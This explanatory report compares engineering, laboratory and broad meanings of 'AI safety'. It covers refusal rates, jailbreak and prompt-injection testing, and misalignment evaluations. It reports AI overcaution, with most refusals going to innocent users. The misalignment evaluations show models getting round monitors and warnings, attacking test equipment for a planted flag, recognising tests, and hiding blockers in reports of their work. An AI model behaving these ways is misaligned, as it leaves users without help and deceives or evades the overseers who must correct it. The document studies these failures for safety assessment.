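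For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by hardware faults, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in the AI. If a model misreads a "slow down" sign in fog, its output is insufficient, and this becomes a safety problem if the car then takes a bend too fast. PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. A draft from August 2024 included a worked example of STPA.

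ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI components into three classes by how well engineers can check them. Existing standards are enough for Class I, which might include a simple formula whose values an engineer has verified. Class II components need additional methods where existing standards fall short. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. ISO and IEC expected deep learning models to fall into Class II or III.

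The standards also classify AI by its role. At level A, the AI is part of the working safety equipment, and at level B, engineers use it only while developing that equipment. At level C, it affects the protective function indirectly, and at level D, engineers have isolated it so that it has no effect on that function.

The hospital's language model would be at level C if a simple program blocked any overdoses it proposed, because the model's mistakes would determine how often the program had to act. Here a better model does change the SIL calculation. If the model proposed a dangerous overdose 0.1 times a year and the tolerable accident rate was the same as for the reactor, the blocking program would need to reach SIL 3. If a better model proposed one only 0.01 times a year, the program could fail on 0.5% of demands, and SIL 2 would be enough.

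ISO and IEC recommend other designs of this kind, such as a conventional controller that takes over when the model behaves strangely, or fixed limits on what the model can do. If the limits are too tight, the model only reproduces what the limiter does and adds nothing. Human supervisors can also introduce new risks. In one of the report's examples, an automated car drives so carefully on black ice that the driver, who has not noticed the ice, takes over.

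Some of the work on these standards overlaps with alignment research. ISO/IEC discuss reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In their example, a camera system earns rewards for detecting people, so it follows the same people around and misses what happens elsewhere. An engineer would treat that as a safety problem if one of the missed events could injure someone.

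Two other documents concentrate on how to argue that a system is safe. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the maker to produce a safety case but does not set a minimum level of performance. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine learning component. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system, work out what the model must do to control them, and then collect evidence about the data, training, tests and deployment. Under this method, a model fails when it does not meet a safety requirement that the engineers derived from the system.

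ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469, which only gives guidance, with a series called TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements for engineers to use together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project notice from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, says an AI committee and a functional safety committee are developing the series jointly. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

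The work has gone slowly. exida, a functional safety consultancy, says that the path to AI in safety systems is longer than people expected, and that crucial methods may still be undiscovered. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, works on the new rules. He wrote in a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), that anyone who defended using AI for safety today would be asked why they took the risk. He added that he might one day have to explain why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident.

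### Which of them cover large language models

None of the published documents contains a method designed for large language models, though some would apply to a language model used for particular tasks. TR 5469 applies to AI in general, so it would cover a language model that formed part of a protective function. The model might well fall into Class III, for which the report provides no adequate method. BSI says that TS 22440 will apply to all types of AI unless a passage states otherwise, and that it will include specific details on machine learning.

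PAS 8800 would cover a language model that performed a safety-related function in an ordinary production car, but it concentrates on well-understood kinds of machine learning and does not describe any one method in detail. UL 4600 would cover a language model inside a self-driving vehicle, because its requirements apply to the whole vehicle whatever technology the maker uses. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, so it fits an image classifier much better than a chatbot.

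None of these methods applies to a general-purpose chatbot on its own. It controls no equipment and has no defined protective function, so there are no demands to count. Ziosi and colleagues find a similar gap in the standards for managing AI risk. Committees wrote most of those standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived.

Agents that act on a computer or a machine are easier to fit into these standards, because testers can count their dangerous actions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. The results could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis, although the framework is not itself a functional safety standard. Engineers would still have to establish how often the agent has the opportunity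 to cause an accident in its job.

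## The laboratories' view: how a model behaves and what it makes possible

AI laboratories have to judge a chatbot before anyone has given it a particular job, the case the engineering standards leave out. Their use of "safety" began with people who worried about machines far cleverer than any that existed, not with those standards, and it gained new meanings once companies started selling chatbots.

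### From runaway machines to content rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found under another name in 2000, spent its early years studying how to build an AI that would stay friendly to people even after it became much more intelligent than them. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox called this kind of work safety engineering and proposed a new science of it, which would aim to build machines that had human-friendly values and provably kept them while improving themselves. They thought it misguided to try to limit the damage by constraining what the machines did, whereas Leveson's method produces little besides constraints.

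In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and five co-authors from Google, OpenAI and two universities, brought the subject closer to ordinary machine learning. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases mattered. It mentions the deliberate use of machine learning to hurt people only as a related problem that others were working on. A safety engineer could have followed the paper's vocabulary without much trouble.

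Chatbots changed how laboratories used the word "safety", because a chatbot can't physically damage anything itself but can explain how to make a bomb. Companies wrote rules about what their models should not produce and trained the models to refuse requests for it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report listed among the model's "safety properties" that it was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Refusing such a request now counted as a safety result, whether or not answering it would have led to harm.

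*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies around the world have begun to publish documents on how they intend their models to behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Anthropic has published a constitution for its model, Claude. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, though Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

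OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as two requirements. The model should respect firm safety boundaries, and it should take account of the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second requirement resembles hazard analysis, but the model has to do it during a conversation, without having seen the setting its actions will affect, such as a hospital ward.

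In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One change he regrets concerns side effects, a modern version of the problem of the robot and the vase. Previously, only OpenAI could override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, but now a user can explicitly override it.

In current documents the word "safety" covers four things: harmful outputs, refusals, misuse and misalignment. The laboratories measure each of them differently.

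### Harmful outputs

OpenAI tests for harmful outputs by giving the model difficult conversations that resemble real ones and measuring how often it responds acceptably. OpenAI calls this the safe completion rate, and counts a completion as safe if neither the response nor any action the model takes is "disallowed according to our safety policies". It chose conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, because the models had nearly reached the maximum score on an older set.

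A good score therefore means that the model followed OpenAI's rules on a set of hard cases. Whether following them prevents harm depends on how good the rules are, which the test does not check. OpenAI also applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay when it believes that a user is under 18, so the same answer can be safe for an adult and unsafe for a minor. An engineer might approve of that, because it takes the context of use into account.

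Some of the tests are meant to measure harm that builds up slowly. For self-harm and emotional reliance, OpenAI simulates a user who keeps talking and reacts to what the model writes. It reports the share of the model's messages that stay within policy. A model that broke policy in one message out of 50 would score 98%, even though that message might be the only one that mattered to a person in crisis.

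In the same document, OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks based on clinicians' work, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already deducted points for long answers, because length alone can raise the score. The result is relevant to the hospital in the earlier example, but it would be the same whether or not the hospital's assistant was reading a stale copy of the record.

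### Refusals and their cost

Refusals follow from the Model Spec's hard rules, which neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the October revision, says these rules mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority among instructions. They prohibit helping with a bomb but not writing a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model insists that the user first justify the tobacco venture ethically. Tobacco kills far more people than home-made bombs do, so the hard rules do not rank requests by expected deaths.

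When OpenAI presented an earlier version of the Spec, it said that one section, "Stay in bounds", was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. Writing the reasons down makes it possible to count how often a model helps when it should have refused and how often it refuses when it should have helped.

The second mistake can easily be the more common one, because most people who ask about dangerous subjects have ordinary reasons. Suppose a model receives 10 million questions a day about poisons, drugs and explosives, and one in 1,000 comes from someone who means harm. If the model refuses 95% of the malicious questions and only 1% of the others, it refuses 9,500 malicious questions and 99,900 innocent ones. More than nine in ten refusals therefore go to people with ordinary reasons for asking, such as nurses, farmers, crime writers and worried parents. When a parent asks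 about something their child has just swallowed, a refusal is itself a hazard, like leaving the hospital patient without a drug.

OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It reports that Astra made a Pareto improvement on its predecessors, meaning it improved on at least one of the two measures without getting worse on the other. The two measures together are better evidence than a refusal rate alone, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on that. The comparison does not establish how many wrong refusals would be worth accepting to prevent one bomb.

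Somebody has to choose that balance, so a released model's refusal rate is partly its maker's choice. OpenAI can adjust the balance after training has begun to show results. It trained Astra so that the company could make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as possibly high-risk. In November 2026, testers of the next version found that it resisted jailbreaks less well. OpenAI responded by adjusting the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

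### Misuse

Tests of misuse involve an attacker. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI had other AI models write prompts that would get past its earlier models. To check whether Astra had only learned the habits of the attackers it trained against, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training. Astra's scores are therefore a fair sign of progress. But the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is less informative than it looks, because the attackers had practised on older models, and OpenAI says those models' low scores are expected.

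A tougher test lets the attacker read the model's answers and try again. OpenAI allows the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one. This is closer to how real attackers behave, and it produces much lower scores. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of resisting 100 of them.

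In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads it follows them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted these attacks in 99.79% of cases, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, used 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code or operated a computer. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, with its safeguards on, and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results show improvement, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's would think the problem was nearly solved.

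All these figures concern what a model is willing to do. Misuse also depends on what it can do, and a higher capability score means more potential for harm. OpenAI judged Astra able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which put it above the company's highest capability threshold for cybersecurity. Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but a criminal who succeeds in jailbreaking Astra gets more capable help with hacking. Refusal rates alone therefore can't show which of the two models adds more risk.

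Testers try to distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards allow by removing those safeguards. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several forms, including one with no biological safeguards either in the model or around it. That version revealed the extent of the model's biological knowledge, and tests of the others showed how much of it a user could get. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, but changes from earlier models were mixed, with no clear jump. These tests do not measure harm. To assess that, researchers measure how much further people with the model get on a task than people with only the internet. Such trials come closest to measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models and technologies already pose.

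### Misalignment

OpenAI tests for misalignment by putting the model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish its task. In one test, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe. In another, the model meets a warning such as "access denied". A third uses hacking exercises in which the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI chose the hardest exercises and planted a second, easier flag in the equipment that ran the test. A well-behaved model should leave that second flag alone. OpenAI devised this test after a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

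| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor has blocked a command | Retrying it or getting round the monitor | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a warning or a locked door | Looking for a way round | 64% | 19% |
| A flag sits in the test equipment | Attacking the equipment | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges improper acts | Following its instructions | 52% | 0% |
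| Ordinary office tasks with traps | Unintended results, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The figures for the blocked command, the warning and the flag come from runs at the highest reasoning effort. The models ran without the protections of the released products, in situations OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures do not estimate how often Astra ignores a warning in ordinary use.

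System safety engineers would like one result from the office tasks. OpenAI normally gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. Adding that policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended results from 18.8% to 8.0%, while replacing Sol with Astra, without the policy, reduced it to 3.4%. The policy achieved about 70% of the reduction that the new model did, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

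OpenAI warns that a zero in the flag test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. By the arithmetic used for the reactor, 300 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and the rate could be higher if the runs did not resemble real work. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests because engineers had deliberately programmed the software to detect a test and clean up the exhaust for its duration. A language model can learn to recognise tests from its training, without anyone programming it to. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes. He concludes that similar scores from one model to the next may mean that developers are losing ground.

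In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec tries to deal with this by instructing the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. The exception is a weak point, because in some of the break-ins during tests in 2026, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation.

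Misalignment also covers dishonesty about work. OpenAI gave its models a task that needed a web search, disabled the search tool and checked whether they disclosed this in their final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, a fault covered in the "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In the hospital, a fault like this could matter more than a wrong dose, because a doctor who is not told that the assistant could not open the morning's blood results may not go and look for them.

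The Model Spec used to separate misaligned goals from execution errors, which are mistakes by a model with the right goals. The October version combines them as failures that originate with the model, and lists them beside harmful instructions and manipulation by third parties. Both kinds of failure can cause the same harm, but Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. He has a point, because more training or a checker can reduce execution errors, while a model with the wrong goals may learn to satisfy the checker.

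### How the International AI Safety Report defines safety

The 2025 International AI Safety Report combined most of these meanings in one definition. It defined a safe system as one that avoids harmful outputs (such as giving users dangerous information), use for malicious purposes, and damaging malfunctions in high-stakes settings. Laboratories tested for roughly these things at the time.

The 2026 edition replaced the list with the shorter definition quoted earlier, under which a safe system is unlikely to cause harm. This is closer to the engineers' definition because it concerns harm rather than output, and because "unlikely" implies that nobody can avoid harm altogether. It still does not specify how much risk is acceptable, or to whom, and the report's definition of a system still leaves out the users, which was Dobbe's complaint about the 2025 edition.

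Other entries in the 2026 glossary draw on both traditions. The glossary includes Leveson's method, STPA, but it defines a "hazard" as an event or activity, whereas Leveson defines it as a state. It also defines "safety fine-tuning" as further training that makes a model safer. That term makes sense only if a model can be more or less safe before anyone uses it.

### The case for judging the model itself

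Safety engineers can fairly ask why anyone would call a program safe before knowing what it is for. The laboratories have a good answer, which starts from what a developer can and cannot control.

A developer decides how to train a model but seldom sees how people use its answers. OpenAI notes that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or intent, how its answer will be used, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A question about how nerve agents stop the breathing could come from a medical student, a novelist or a poisoner, and the developer has to decide how the model should respond to all three. A hospital can analyse its own ward, but nobody could draw the control structure for a chatbot that a billion people use for homework, contracts and disputes with landlords. If the developer waited for someone to define the model's job, the model would never be ready for most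 of its users.

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home usually has no pharmacist to check the answer. The model and its maker's filters are then nearly the whole system, so the model's behaviour matters a great deal. If a billion people each had one conversation a day and one conversation in 10 million went disastrously wrong, 100 people a day would be harmed. A developer that halved that rate would spare 50 people a day, across every country and even in uses it didn't know about.

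Some of the harms that developers worry about have no record to learn from. The calculation for the reactor started from a known rate of overheating, about once in ten years. No one has a comparable figure for epidemics that someone started with a chatbot's help, and waiting to collect one would mean letting them happen. Developers can test beforehand whether a model has the dangerous knowledge and whether it will give it to users. People disagree about whether such disasters belong under "safety", but if they do, these tests are among the few sources of evidence. The lack of a record is a stronger objection to numerical risk targets than to hazard analysis, because Leveson's method works back from a possible loss to the ways it could come about and does not need an accident to have happened first.

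The developer is also often the only one that can repair the model. SecureBio reported in its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade biological screening once the outer filters were off. It received updated versions on 6 November, and OpenAI's revised model refused every such request. A hospital or bank that found the same fault could have added a filter or cancelled its subscription, but it could not have changed the model for everyone else.

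That last argument holds for models that companies keep on their own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone with the skill can retrain the model to improve or remove its refusals. The developer has only one chance to get the model right, before release, which makes its tests more important. But a refusal score describes only the version the developer published.

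OpenAI explains that the Model Spec describes the model, not the product around it, and that "safety is much more than model behavior". It also grants that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and value judgements. Leveson could agree with both statements, but she would still want to know who will examine the context, since the developer cannot see it and the hospital, as Habli observes, often cannot see enough of the model.

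## A third view: safety as the prevention of every harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for the third view, that AI safety should cover every harm AI can cause, from biased hiring decisions to human extinction. Their definition includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce such harm, even harm done while a company is still developing a model, such as the environmental damage from training it.

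### Three ideas of what the field is

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but often work with a narrower one. Many treat AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. If that meant only sharing engineers' wish to reduce harm, it would be the same as the all-harms definition, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini take it to mean that AI safety research must use engineers' methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

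The three definitions would sort research projects roughly like this:

| Project | Every harm | Future catastrophes | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing how a hospital's model handles unusual records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measuring bias in a hiring program | Yes | No | Only with engineering methods |
| Asking whether very capable AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drafting a licensing law for the largest models | Yes | Yes | No |
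| Designing new forms of political representation that use AI | No | No | No |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best, regardless of which one people use now. They want it to explain why the work at the centre of the field belongs together and to help reduce harm.

They argue that the catastrophe definition explains the field badly because most technical work is on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such material. A definition that puts these two problems in different fields hides their common cause.

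They say the engineering definition leaves out some of the field's central questions. One is whether an intelligent AI would have reason to gather resources and power whatever its final goal, a question researchers have mostly addressed through philosophical argument. The definition also leaves out work on what it would mean to align AI with human values, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them.

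The licensing example is weak, because Leveson's kind of engineering covers organisations as well as machines. She could treat a licensing law as a constraint that a regulator places on a developer, and look for ways the law might fail. The philosophical work is a better example. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves count research on badly specified rewards as hazard analysis, and someone could describe arguments about power-seeking as a search for hazards in systems nobody has built yet.

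Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imagined research communities by how much harm each would prevent. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only projects on future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, because the others would reject some good projects in advance. They respond to the worry that catastrophes would then get less attention by arguing that work on them would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not.

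This conclusion follows almost directly from the comparison, since a community that can rank projects accurately will always do better with more to choose from. Real funders can't rank projects nearly as accurately. Suppose one project would prevent ten deaths from faulty hospital software, and another would slightly reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people. The second project would save 100 lives on average if it reduced that chance by one in a million, but only a tenth of a life if it reduced it by one in a billion. Nobody can measure which figure is right, so funders with the same definition of safety could still rank the two projects in opposite orders.

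Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make practical recommendations that do not depend on a perfect ranking. They want researchers who study social harms to publish in the same places as those who study catastrophic harms, and they want laboratories to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### What a claim of safety would mean

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition, though wide, is not trivial, because it still excludes a good deal. Research on whether a company has the right to make decisions for the public doesn't have to count as AI safety, because it is about legitimacy. Nor does helping someone challenge an unfair decision, which may be about justice for that person without preventing any future harm.

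That is a good answer for the name of a research field. But their definition depends on a project's aim, and a project can aim to reduce harm and fail, so the definition gives no test for whether a particular product is safe.

Suppose the maker of the hospital assistant described earlier called it "safe" in the widest sense. The hospital manager might then expect it to propose the right doses, protect patients' records, serve every ethnic group equally well and leave junior doctors' skills intact. Suppose an update then prevents two overdoses a year but makes the advice worse for patients who speak little English. Nobody can say whether the update made the assistant safer without deciding how to weigh one harm against the other.

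The same problem arises in law. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and major financial damage. A model could be safe under the bill but fall short of the blueprint, or follow the blueprint and still cause a disaster. Wang thinks a loosely defined shared term helps groups that disagree work together. That may be true in a negotiation, but a buyer told only that a model is "safe" would not know which of the two standards it met.

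Leveson's losses can be almost as varied as the harms in this view, but stakeholders list them in advance, so a reader can check the evidence against each one. A safety claim that covered social harms could be just as informative if it came with such a list. Without one, the more harms "safe" might cover, the less a reader can conclude from it about any particular harm.

### How the word spread

While Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend a wide meaning of "safety", Fearnley and Habli describe how its meaning has widened. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to cover more over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against those with less power. The word later came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder acts, including unintended ones.

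Fearnley and Habli start with safety science, where harm to health already included severe psychological injury, and engineers also worried about pilots overloaded by crowded cockpit displays. They argue that "safety" then expanded to include systemic injustice and human extinction. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain included bias and disruption to jobs among its societal harms. The term also expanded to include milder harms, such as lowered mood and reduced emotional wellbeing. Some researchers now want safety tests for language models to cover offensive language, partly because of its effect on users' mental health.

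They explain this mainly by what AI can now do. A nuclear plant has clear boundaries and fails in well-understood ways. A chatbot can cause harms that older machines could not, because it can adapt to one lonely person's feelings while talking to millions of others.

The explanation fits wellbeing better than extinction. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance make sense only because people now confide in chatbots. But Yampolskiy and Fox used "safety engineering" for the control of superintelligent machines in 2012, long before anyone had a chatbot like today's. People with a different worry introduced that meaning, and better technology later gave them a larger audience. Fearnley and Habli do allow for other causes, including political ones.

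Fearnley and Habli list benefits and costs of the change without calling it progress or decline. A wider meaning encourages people who manage risk to look at more kinds of harm, at how those harms combine, and at how reducing one affects the others. It could also improve safety cases, because developers would have to state which harms they had considered and for whom they had made the risk acceptable. They support this second benefit mostly with papers that propose wider safety cases, so it remains largely unproven.

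Defining safety this broadly causes quarrels over what belongs in the field and creates more work than any single discipline could manage. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Mixing safety with other good qualities can also make it harder to choose tests and weigh trade-offs, and easier for companies to pass off general improvements as safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word becomes "operationally meaningless", but that a strictly traditional meaning could leave out real harms. They ask people to state which meaning they are using.

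### Extinction and bank loans

In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, called for a wider meaning of "safety" in the journal *Science*. They wrote that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe means reducing those risks too. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the article as a case against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI's risks within the wider social systems that AI is part of.

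American officials soon used the word in a similar way. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. She asked whether it was not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the opposite complaint in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024). He said that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans needed different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

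The two problems do require different work. A bank can compare its decisions on similar applicants, find a bias and correct it, and a regulator can order compensation, but nobody could correct a mistake after extinction. Even so, problems that share a name can be treated differently, as bird strikes and tired pilots are in aviation safety. Yudkowsky's point is stronger for budgets and promises, because a company or agency that promised to spend more on "AI safety" could keep that promise by working only on whichever problem was cheaper.

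Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on AI bias were widening the meaning of "safety" to kill efforts to prevent human extinction. His only evidence of that motive was their scorn for the risk. Nelson told Albergotti that the word had always had a broad meaning in universities and in companies' trust and safety teams, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. The institute's description of its work, which Fearnley and Habli quote, also mentions biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy.

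### What researchers have worked on

Unlike Nelson, Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade, a small group worried about catastrophe used "AI safety" as an informal term. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, to find out what AI safety research had covered.

In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that also used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". That gave them 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept only papers whose stated motivation included the need for safe AI and whose lessons extended beyond one narrow application.

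| Risk | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | A classifier fails on corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Nobody can tell how a model reached its answer |
| Misspecified systems | 66 | Engineers get the requirements wrong |
| Lack of control | 57 | An agent's goals differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | A robot tries something dangerous while learning |
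| Adversarial attacks | 49 | Someone alters an image to fool a model |
| Changing conditions | 47 | A model meets data unlike its training data |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | An AI resists correction |

The numbers add up to 475 because some papers dealt with more than one risk. About 29% of the papers covered noise and outliers. Only 5% covered undesirable behaviour, the group that includes the papers on existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article about the review, adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies.

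The review shows that plenty of research fits a wide meaning of safety, but it doesn't show who used the phrase "AI safety", because the search did not require it. A statistician who wrote about "robust" classification of noisy data could qualify without ever using the phrase. As Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, the search also missed most of what people worried about extinction write, since much of it appears on online forums. The 5% also leaves out some research on alignment, because the review puts papers about agents with the wrong goals under lack of control.

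Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice. Leveson would probably say that much of AI safety extends reliability engineering instead, since a classifier that works reliably on noisy data may still be part of a dangerous system. Only seven of the 383 papers were mainly about real-world testing.

A later count also began with a set definition of safety, but a narrower one, and its results differed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It put fairness and reliability in separate categories from safety, which left 2,328 safety papers. Their most common topics were how models work inside and how to train them to be aligned. About nine in ten of these papers dated from 2024 or later, after Gyevnar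 and Kasirzadeh had finished their search.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's hope of a single field also depends on whether safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used lists of keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences into safety and ethics. Fewer than one paper in ten matched both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics specialists' were with other ethics specialists. But just over half of these authors were not specialists, because their papers together matched keywords from both lists.

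## The charge that AI companies have taken over the word, and the replies

Fearnley and Habli attribute the wider meaning of "safety" mainly to changes in technology. Khlaaf and Myers West instead blame AI developers, whom they accuse of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones that make it easier to deploy AI quickly. They direct this charge mostly at companies, but also at AI safety organisations.

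The charge combines three claims: that the meaning of the word changed, that companies benefit from the change, and that they intend to mislead people. Comparing definitions can show that the meaning changed, but not who benefited or what anyone intended.

### The argument for "safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf had worked as a safety engineer on nuclear and aviation systems, and then at OpenAI. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI researchers were confusing safety with alignment. Alignment with human values is what engineers call a requirement, a statement of what people want a system to do. Safety engineers instead ask what harm could result, even if the system does exactly what people want.

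Khlaaf wrote that developers who measure safety by whether a system does what was intended have abdicated safety. A driverless delivery van that perfectly pursues the goal of arriving on time still needs a limit on how close it may come to a cyclist, and engineers would base that limit on the possible collision rather than the timetable.

She also said that alignment should not count as part of safety, which goes too far. Her own account of safety includes failures that occur while a system is carrying out what its makers intended. An AI agent that deletes files it was never asked to touch fails in this way, and alignment research that prevents it removes a hazard. But alignment research can't find the hazards that come from a badly chosen aim.

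In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West added that developers confuse safety with capabilities. Laboratories test whether a model could help someone to build a weapon or break into a computer, and they present the results as safety evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West object that these tests rely on hypothetical scenarios, that people have always found ways to misuse new technology, and that a broad potential for misuse is not a hazard of any particular system. A test of whether a model can write malicious code would not reveal that a hospital's assistant is still reading last night's blood results. They accept that hazard analysis can improve tests of capabilities. Engineers disagree about whether misuse belongs under safety, and Leveson has included intentional losses. This part of the argument therefore represents the view of one school of engineering.

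Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how AI laboratories use borrowed terms. In cybersecurity, a "red team" stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI laboratories use "red-teaming" to mean trying to get harmful output from a model and then improving its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think this is closer to what engineers call stress-testing, which involves trying extreme inputs, except that the laboratories have no defined setting against which to judge the harm. They make a similar complaint about safety cases. Someone who knows the older meanings may conclude that a developer has met certain standards when it has never shown that it does. In 2023 Khlaaf had warned that misused terms could give people "a false sense of safety".

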